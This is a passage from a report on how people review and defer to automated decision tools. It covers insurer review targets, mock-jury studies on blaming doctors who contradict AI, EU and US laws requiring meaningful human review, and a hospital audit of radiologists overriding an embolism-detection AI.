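The high reversal rate still suggests that the reasoning behind contested refusals is often wrong, and that many patients who did not appeal might have won. That is a good reason to audit the unappealed cases, but the rate cannot replace an audit. The Texas figures for WISeR raise the same difficulty to a lesser degree. The 22 later approvals out of 38 describe the whole group if a physician reviews every request that fails at first, but they partly reflect which doctors persisted if a second review happens only when the requesting doctor pushes for one.

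### Two places to apply pressure

Under WISeR, the treating doctor can still recommend and perform the procedure but may not be paid for it. The doctor also remains responsible for the patient's health, including in a malpractice case, while a company that never meets the patient controls payment. The doctor's disagreement is visible because each resubmission, call to a reviewer or appeal leaves a record.

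The alleged nH Predict target applies to the insurer's own reviewers, whose disagreement is much harder to see. A reviewer who thinks a patient needs another week but fears missing the target can approve the predicted stay. The file then shows that a qualified person reached the same answer as the tool. The patient's doctor may object, but there is no record that the reviewer, who had the power to extend the stay, had any doubts.

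In both systems, a clinician can sign a decision while under strong pressure. In WISeR the pressure comes from the company's revenue, and there is little evidence yet of how much of it reaches the clinicians. In the UnitedHealth case, managers allegedly pressured reviewers directly and threatened their jobs, which is closer to the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Both kinds of pressure would push reviewers towards approving less care, because a reviewer who approves a doubtful WISeR request loses the company a payment, and a UnitedHealth reviewer who extends a stay moves further from the target. Some states now want insurers to show that a human really reviewed a refusal, but a rule that checks only for a signature would not detect either kind of pressure.

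Records the organisations already hold could show whether reviewers are deferring to the software. For WISeR, CMS could publish how often each company's clinicians approve requests that the software did not, with a separate count of cases in which the requesting doctor supplied no new information. A company whose clinicians almost never do so would deserve an audit. For nH Predict, the test is whether approved stays moved closer to the tool's estimates soon after the reported change from a 3% target to a 1% target. If they did, with no change to the tool or the mix of patients, the target probably determined when some people went home.

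## Mock-jury experiments: who is blamed for disagreeing with an AI

An insurance reviewer who rejects the software's answer may have to defend that decision to a manager, while a doctor may have to defend it to a jury that already knows the software was right. There are few real verdicts in such cases. Most American malpractice cases settle before trial, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has only just received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Researchers have therefore invented cases and asked people to judge them.

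### Five versions of a missed diagnosis

In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Another 682 judged one who had missed a cancer in a patient's chest. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, the cancer patient was treated late and died.

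Each participant read one of five versions of a case, which differed only in what they said about AI, and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no and so sided with the patient, based on figures in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
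|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In every version, the radiologist missed the bleed or the cancer. When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Participants were not significantly less likely to side against the radiologist when the AI also missed the finding than when no AI was used. Most of the gap therefore came from extra blame for contradicting an AI that was right, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty".

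The two error rates describe different mistakes, and the same AI could have both. Out of 1,000 scans, it might flag 100 and be wrong about 50 of them, and clear the other 900 and be wrong about nine. Disclosing these rates greatly reduced blame for the radiologist in the brain case. In the cancer case, blame fell by only 6 or 7 percentage points, and with roughly 136 people reading each version, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

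Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the 50% rate well, but a 1% error rate makes an AI look very reliable. Participants who read the 1% figure may instead have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable system missed it. If so, telling a jury that an AI's alarms are almost always right would hurt the case of a radiologist who had ignored one. The researchers tested only one rate of each kind, so they could not check this.

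Even when participants knew the error rates, they sided more often against the radiologist who missed the bleed and contradicted the AI (48.8%) than against the one who missed it and agreed with the AI (34.0%). A radiologist who expected a court to hear the error rates would have less to fear overall, but would still be safer agreeing with the AI.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

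The team's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), tested whether the radiologist's way of working also affects blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The usual drug dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, so a radiologist first checked a brain scan for bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

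In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) after the single reading and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the share who blamed the radiologist when there was no AI, so the double reading removed roughly all of the extra blame.

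The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second reading did not help this patient, and participants were responding to the procedure. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that they may reward a deliberate process, whereas a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. But it is hard to see a single reading as deference when the radiologist had just contradicted the machine. Perhaps two readings seem more careful than one. A third version of the experiment, in which the radiologist saw the AI's result before both readings, would show whether the order matters or only the number of readings.

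Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC that each practice will have to weigh the time against the legal risk. A recorded first opinion could also count against a doctor. If a radiologist correctly reports a bleed and then withdraws the report because the AI cleared the scan, the file will show that the radiologist gave up the right answer. Neither experiment included that situation.

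### Why a cautious doctor would lean towards the machine

Baird describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird argues that patients then go through the worry and discomfort of follow-up tests that the radiologist would not otherwise have ordered.

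The brain-bleed figures give a rough idea of how far this could shift a decision. Suppose a false alarm causes the radiologist 10 units of trouble and losing a lawsuit causes 100. If every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and real juries behave like the participants, a miss causes 56 units on average without AI and 73 if the AI had flagged the scan. By the same arithmetic as for the child protection caseworker, a radiologist without AI should clear any scan with less than a 15% chance of a bleed. Once the AI has flagged the scan, the threshold falls to 12%. A radiologist who still puts the chance at 14% after taking the AI's alarm into account would report a possible bleed purely for legal protection.

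Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, predict a stronger pull when the AI gives no reasons for its answers. In their model, a doctor who wrongly disagrees with the AI carries all the liability, while one who agrees with a wrong answer may share it with the manufacturer. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right and *s* the share of liability that the doctor keeps after agreeing with a wrong answer. Agreeing is then the safer choice whenever

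*p* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

If agreeing with the AI doesn't reduce the doctor's liability, *s* is 1 and the doctor should agree only when the AI is more likely right than wrong. If agreeing halves the liability, the threshold falls to a one-in-three chance that the AI is right, so a doctor who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong would still do better to agree.

The model leaves out the doctor's concern for the patient and assumes that agreeing with the AI shifts blame. Bernstein and Baird's first experiment gives little support for that assumption, because participants did not blame the radiologist significantly less when the AI also missed the bleed. But they judged only the radiologist and could not blame a manufacturer.

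Some doctors already think about AI in terms of legal risk. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, three of whom worried that AI could upset the ways they now limit that risk. One said they had no good plan for documenting their decisions about an AI's recommendation, because of the legal side. Another said that following the institution's guidelines "protects you from liability." If a hospital's guidelines required AI approval, doctors might therefore feel even safer agreeing with the AI.

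### When following the machine causes the harm

Bernstein and Baird's cases all involve something the radiologist failed to find. In some versions the AI missed it too, but the AI did not cause the radiologist's mistake. Whether agreeing with an AI is the safer choice also depends on how people judge a doctor who harms a patient by following an AI's bad advice.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a case about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, so the AI's advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor rejected it. American adults rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

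Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the researchers recruited German doctors as well as members of the public. Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI | Unusual dose, as the AI advised | Unusual dose, against the AI |
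|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The later paper prints the figure of 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

In the 2020 experiment, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. The American participants therefore cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than whether the treatment was standard, even though following the AI had hurt the patient.

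The same pattern appeared among Americans in 2023, but the benefit of the AI's support was only 0.42 points, about a third as large as before. Attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from recruiting people through another survey company. The benefit was even smaller among German adults, and it almost disappeared for the unusual dose.

Medical training did not make the German doctors more tolerant of disagreement with the AI. They were lenient overall, but gave their lowest rating to a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose. When the AI had recommended the unusual dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one. All 248 doctors came from four academic hospitals, so they may differ from the experts that courts appoint.

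Legal scholars had expected that rejecting an AI's unusual advice would be the safe course, since the law tends to favour standard care. None of the four groups clearly favoured a doctor who rejected such advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice alike, but their test treats any gap smaller than about 0.8 points as equivalent, so it rules out only a fairly large difference.

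These results cover much of what the radiology experiments left out. People judged following a wrong AI no more harshly than rejecting a right one, and often less harshly. Agreeing is still not always safer, because the risk of liability also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed, as Tobia and colleagues note. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that the AI is wrong, and would lose a lawsuit half the time after wrongly agreeing and three-quarters of the time after wrongly disagreeing. The doctor then has a 45% chance of losing a lawsuit by agreeing and a 7.5% chance by disagreeing. Fear of a jury should therefore change decisions mainly when the doctor is unsure whether the AI is right.

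These participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together after hearing experts for each side, who might explain why the AI's alarm was easy to dismiss. The chemotherapy case comes closest to an AI approval rule because the hospital used the AI routinely, but the doctor was still free to reject its advice. None of the experiments asked participants to judge a doctor who had broken an employer's rule by overriding the AI.

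### Punishing people who ignore advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured punishment with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and the decision-maker lost three points for every point spent.

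They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. The average fell to 4.33 when an AI had recommended the selfish choice and rose to 6.03 when it had recommended the generous one. Even people who made the generous choice received slightly more punishment if they had gone against the AI's advice (2.21 points) than if they had followed it (1.74).

Following bad advice therefore reduced punishment here, whereas the radiologist was not significantly protected when the AI made the same mistake. This is probably because advice can help explain a selfish choice, while an AI's failure to see a bleed does not explain why the radiologist also missed it. The chemotherapy experiments fit this explanation, since the AI gave its advice before the doctor decided and could have influenced the decision.

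Human advice had almost the same effect on punishment as AI advice, so jurors might be just as hard on a radiologist who ignored a correct warning from a colleague. Bernstein and Baird did not test a human second opinion, so their results cannot show that the "AI penalty" is specific to AI. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because a selfish choice is deliberate and a missed bleed is not.

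### How clinicians divide the blame

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs by itself. In each of four scenarios, the AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the AI had acted without alerting anyone. In the other two, it had referred the case to the patient's clinician, who agreed with it and recorded why.

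The clinicians rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. In every scenario, their average rating was higher for the organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) than for the individuals (the clinician and the patient). The gap was narrowest when the AI had reported uncertainty and the clinician had agreed with it anyway. They held the clinician slightly less responsible, by 0.16 points, when the AI had reported high confidence.

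The survey seems to conflict with the chemotherapy results. The clinicians surveyed thought that approving a prescription brought some responsibility, while the mock jurors were easier on doctors who went along with the AI. But the clinicians compared approval with never having seen the case, while the jurors compared it with refusal. Both groups could be right if a doctor whose signature is required takes on some blame by being involved and can limit it by agreeing with the AI.

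The mock jurors and the clinicians disagree more clearly about who else should answer for the harm. The jurors had only a doctor to judge, whereas the clinicians could spread responsibility across the organisations that built, cleared and deployed the AI. Clinicians also have an obvious interest in the answer. One wrote that if the clinician was held responsible at all, "I would never want to use AI." Most respondents worked in a single university hospital system, and none of the scenarios involved a clinician who refused the AI's prescription, so the survey cannot show whether clinicians would be more lenient than jurors towards a colleague who disagreed with the AI.

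*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* reports two studies, led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim, in which members of the public held a hospital more responsible for harm involving AI than for harm involving a doctor alone, and were more likely to consider legal action. These reactions were weaker when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. A hospital therefore has a reason to keep a doctor visibly involved in decisions made with AI, even if that doctor has good legal reasons to agree with the AI.

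## Laws that require a real human decision

Like hospitals, many organisations have a legal reason to add a person to a decision that a machine mostly makes. Some laws regulate a decision heavily if a machine made it alone, but lightly or not at all if a human took part. An organisation can therefore benefit from a person's signature even if that person did nothing else, so courts and lawmakers have had to define how much the person must do.

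The laws in this section apply to a wide range of software, from ordinary statistical scores to modern AI. Lawmakers mostly had in mind a machine that proposes a decision and a human who confirms it, but some of their tests would also cover a rule that requires AI approval.

### When a human's part is too small to count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

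If any human involvement exempted a decision from the article, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". European data protection regulators therefore advised that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information as well as the machine's output.

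The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that employees investigated the flags. The appeal court did not accept it, because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. It described the employees' role as little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had to prove that the review was real, which is much easier for drivers than having to prove themselves that it was fake.

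In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information. It argued that it only estimated probabilities and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A prediction can therefore legally count as a decision, even if it contains no advice, when the people who receive it nearly always act on it.

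This reasoning is a problem for organisations that let software veto human decisions. Suppose a loan officer wants to lend and the bank's software blocks the loan. A human took part, but nobody had the authority to change the outcome, so the refusal looks more automated than one an employee had to confirm. Neither court ruled on such a veto, but a bank would have a weak case if it relied on the loan officer's involvement.

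To show that its review was real, a company in Uber's position would need records of who the reviewers were, what they read, whether they contacted the person and how often they rejected the software's flags. Workload figures would also help. If five reviewers closed 600 fraud flags in a seven-hour day, they spent an average of three and a half minutes on each, hardly enough time to read a driver's trip history, let alone phone the driver.

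### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

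Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, give them the support they need, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

The duty about automation bias is weak, because people can know about a machine's failings and still follow it, as the students in the flight simulator did. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty falls mainly on the builder, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people work. For example, a software company that puts a warning on the screen has no control over how many cases are waiting for review.

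When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26's requirement of authority matters most for AI approval rules. An employer whose written policy stops staff from acting until the AI approves would struggle to show that staff have the authority to override it. The best evidence of compliance would be training records, a procedure that lets staff override the system, and examples of overrides that managers accepted. Logs alone would prove little, since they may record the system's output but not what the reviewer thought of it.

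The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Many of the systems in the earlier sections might therefore fall outside it, including the Home Office's case-sorting tool if an EU country used one like it. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software, because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

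### California: a human who must corroborate

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to discipline and dismissal but not to hiring. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) described it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026).

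The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". If that person cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The reviewer's objection binds the employer, which on paper gives the reviewer more power than the EU laws do.

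The statute does much less to ensure that the reviewer is able to object. It does not require training, independence or a minimum amount of time, so an employer can choose someone who has never disagreed with the system. It also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty warehouse scanner records 40 missed items for one worker and the software recommends dismissal, a reviewer who checks the scanner's records will find the same 40 items and can report that the data support the decision. Work samples or an interview with a colleague might expose the fault, but the statute makes these optional.

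The task itself may also encourage agreement, since someone told to corroborate a decision will probably look for evidence in its favour.

SB 947 does not help a manager who wants to keep an employee the software has marked for dismissal. The employer can still make that manager write a justification or persuade a superior. If the manager gives in, the law requires only that somebody corroborate the dismissal, and the manager's own signature could be the proof.

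The burden of proof is the most useful part of the law. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The statute does not require the employer to keep records of the review, but an employer without them would struggle to prove either point. The employer must also give the dismissed employee a notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output.

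The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 200 people without a real review would face $100,000 in penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation, and a court could add punitive damages and legal fees. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. A union can agree to waive the law if the contract protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

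Separate California privacy rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. They regulate systems that make important decisions without "human involvement". Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A company that meets this test is outside the rules, much as it would be under Article 22, but the California test is clearer about what the company must prove.

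### Colorado: a presumption that the score mattered

Colorado has gone furthest in making employers prove that their human review was real. Its 2026 law on automated decisions covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and other matters. Under rules the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November, a score, ranking or recommendation about a person is presumed to have influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision.

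In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) quotes an example from the adopted rules in which a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

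Under the rules, the employer can offer evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the score and had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. It can also offer evidence that this person had the authority and expertise to do the review, or that the decision went against the score.

The attorney general's office had considered two versions of the draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under one, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the machine's output. Researchers use such first answers to measure how far advice changes a decision. The other version focused on whether the person had reviewed enough other information and had the authority and knowledge to decide. The adopted rules are closer to this second version.

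That choice means the rules test effort better than they test deference. A caseworker might spend an hour reading the whole file, conclude that the case should be closed, but keep it open because the software recommended that and a supervisor would question closing it. The file would show that the caseworker had the time, information, expertise and formal authority to decide. Only a record of the caseworker's first judgement would show that the software had changed the outcome.

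An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids the law's main duties for that decision. Otherwise, within 30 days it must send a rejected candidate an explanation that includes the software's role. The candidate can then ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days, to the extent commercially reasonable. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explains that the reviewer must have training, consider relevant evidence and be able to override the decision. Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in this review.

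Employers must keep records for three years and face fines of up to $20,000 per violation, National Law Review reports. Under this law, the 200 dismissals in the California example could bring fines of up to $4 million instead of $100,000. But only the attorney general can enforce it, and employers have 60 days to fix a violation.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado cannot enforce it yet. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026. A court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this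 promise is not binding and that businesses needed at least another year to prepare.

### What would prove that a review was real

| Law | Information | Time | Authority to disagree | Record of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (with regulators' guidance) | All relevant data | Not mentioned | Required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Not mentioned, apart from "support" | Required | Not required, but system logs for six months |
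| California, SB 947 | Data behind the output, or other supporting material | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but an objection blocks use of the output | Not required |
| Colorado rules | Substantial information other than the output | "Reasonably necessary" time counts as evidence | Counts as evidence | A decision against the output counts as evidence |

Lawmakers leave out review time more often than any other condition, although it is among the easiest to check. Under Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, a clinician must review every refusal but may do so in seconds.

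Override records are useful but easy to misread. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time and a careful reviewer catches every error. Over 30 decisions, there is about a 40% chance that the system makes no errors and the reviewer has nothing to override. Over 200 decisions, that chance falls to about 0.2%. A small employer with no overrides may therefore have had no errors to catch, but the same record at a large employer is cause for concern.

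If a few overrides help prove that a review was real, employers could also encourage staff to reject the occasional borderline recommendation and accept everything else. An inspector should therefore look at which recommendations staff rejected, whether they had good reasons, and what happened to them afterwards. Without such records, outsiders have to argue from screen designs and user guides, as Privacy International did in its complaint about British immigration tools.

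### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that better proof of human review would not fix the underlying problem. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that humans keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

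Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Restricting "solely" automated decisions has little effect, because most high-stakes government tools already have a human who makes the final decision. Giving that human more discretion often does not help either, because people are poor at recognising which outputs are wrong. He cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and American judges who overrode recommendations to release people and detained too many as a result. He adds that the policies asking for "meaningful" oversight did not define it. They usually called for the power to override the tool, an understanding of it and independence from its advice. In his view, the power to override already exists in many places without improving decisions, and the other two are very hard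 to achieve.

The second objection is that promising human oversight makes a bad tool easier to adopt. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, despite its known flaws, on the understanding that they would use their discretion. Allegheny County wrote in 2019 that its child protection tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own judgement. The county's software had been showing incorrect scores to those staff until February of that year.

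The Allegheny case supports the second objection better than the first. Hotline staff noticed many scores that were too low, which Green acknowledges as an exception. The best tenth of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also improved on the algorithm. The "cannot" in the first objection is therefore too strong, although most of the judges in that study made things worse. But the hotline staff's skill did not get the software repaired, and it gave the county a reason to tell the public that errors were under control.

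Colorado's rules describe a real review in some detail, which addresses Green's complaint about definitions. His complaint about ability remains, because a recruiter with plenty of time, information and authority may still be bad at judging when the score is wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

Green also warns that these policies let agencies and software vendors shift accountability to front-line staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human who barely controls a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

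One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion focused on the fatal mistakes they made. Elish points to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice and then required them to take over in an emergency.

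The caseworker from the first section could easily be in the same position. If management scores staff on how closely they match the software, the caseworker has the formal power to overrule it but a strong reason not to. When a family suffers because a file stayed open for months, the file shows the caseworker's signature on the decision but doesn't mention the scoring policy.

The Uber ruling works against this, because the court treated the reviewers' part as symbolic and held the company responsible for the decision. But laws that demand better evidence of human review could make the problem worse, because a file proving that a manager had enough time, information, expertise and authority also shows the public whom to blame. ICE used a similar argument in New York, defending its near-total refusal to release people by insisting that officers had considered each person individually.

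### Testing the institution's choice first

Green would instead require the institution to justify the tool before anyone has to oversee it. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If the tool violates basic rights, fits the task badly or cannot be trusted, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also need evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. It would then publish this justification, and could adopt the tool only after public review and approval.

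For the child protection office, that would mean a trial before launch. The office would plant errors in some of the software's scores, then have some caseworkers assess old files with the software and others without it. If the caseworkers using the software accepted most of the planted errors, the office could not tell the public that its caseworkers were a safeguard.

The EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders and certain insurers, to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work. These organizations must send the results to a regulator, but they do not need public approval or experimental evidence that the oversight works.

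Defenders of individual review reply that an institution can test only a tool's average performance, while each decision affects one person. A trial might show that software is right 95% of the time but not that it has confused a particular applicant with someone of the same name. Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, argues that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded from the Allegheny fault that staff with access to the original records can protect families from errors nobody anticipated.

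Public approval could also become a formality. A county board might approve a long technical report without examining it closely, and the agency could then use that vote to deflect criticism, just as it once used its caseworkers' discretion. Trials take time and money, and a small agency might give up a useful tool because it could not afford a trial.

These objections support keeping individual review but are weak reasons to skip the institutional test, because review and testing catch different mistakes. A caseworker can notice a wrong address, while a trial can reveal errors that nearly every reviewer accepts, like the reporting mistakes that most of Beck and colleagues' participants missed. Green would still allow human oversight, but would require evidence that it works before a government relies on it.

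### Which laws reach the organisation behind the rule

None of these four laws fines the employee who signed. They differ in how much of the employer's conduct a judge or inspector would examine.

SB 947 regulates little beyond whether a human corroborated a dismissal, and an employer can meet that requirement without changing the workload, the targets or the software. Article 22 covers more since the two court rulings. The Uber ruling allows a court to examine how a company staffs its reviews, and the SCHUFA ruling extends the article to the company that produced the score. But the article does not apply if a capable reviewer with real authority considered the case properly, even if the tool was bad.

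Article 26 of the AI Act applies most directly to the organisation that wrote the approval rule, because it requires that organisation to give its reviewers authority and support. The GDPR and the AI Act also allow much larger fines than the American laws. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching these articles is the higher of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR, and the higher of €15 million or 3% under the AI Act. However, Article 26 will remain untested for at least another year.

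Colorado's rules would cover many approval rules but would not forbid them. If a company barred managers from hiring anyone who scored below 70, the managers would lack the authority needed to rebut the presumption. The company could keep its cut-off as long as it told rejected candidates about the software and offered them the required review.

All four laws are weakest against a conformity target. A reviewer may have an hour for each case, full access to the records and written permission to disagree, and still expect a bad appraisal for disagreeing. A judge could treat such a target as proof that the reviewer lacked real authority under Article 22, Article 26 or Colorado's rules. But the judge would first have to learn that the target exists, and none of these laws specifically requires an employer to disclose how it rewards or disciplines its reviewers. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth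 over its alleged 1% target had help from journalists who had obtained internal documents.

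## Designs that protect human disagreement

A law can give reviewers the right to override a machine, but an organisation benefits only if enough of their overrides are correct. Suppose a case has two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Overrides then improve results only if more than half of them are correct. If missing a danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, overriding the machine's all-clears improves results as long as more than one in five of those overrides is correct.

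### When disagreement is worth protecting

Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, used an AI tool to check 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Its radiologists saw the AI's result and could reject it, which they did in about 2% of scans. Specialists later judged that the radiologists had been right in 88.7% of these disagreements, according to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*. The specialists upheld 85.6% of the radiologists' rejections of an AI alarm and 89.8% of the radiologists' reports of a clot where the AI had found none.

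These disagreements were rare, but they included 15% of all confirmed embolisms, in which the AI missed the clot and a radiologist found it. A rule requiring the AI's approval to report a clot would have blocked all of those diagnoses while raising the agreement rate.

Chest specialists independently reviewed every scan on which the AI and the original radiologist had differed, and their opinion determined which was right. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, describes this review as part of the network's quality process, in which staff amended the patient's report where necessary. An earlier analysis of the same scans, presented in December 2024, found the radiologists right in only 77% of disagreements, and neither account explains why the figure changed. Because the specialists reviewed only disagreements, if a radiologist noticed a clot but dropped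 the finding because the AI had found none, the scan counted as an agreement and they did not review it.

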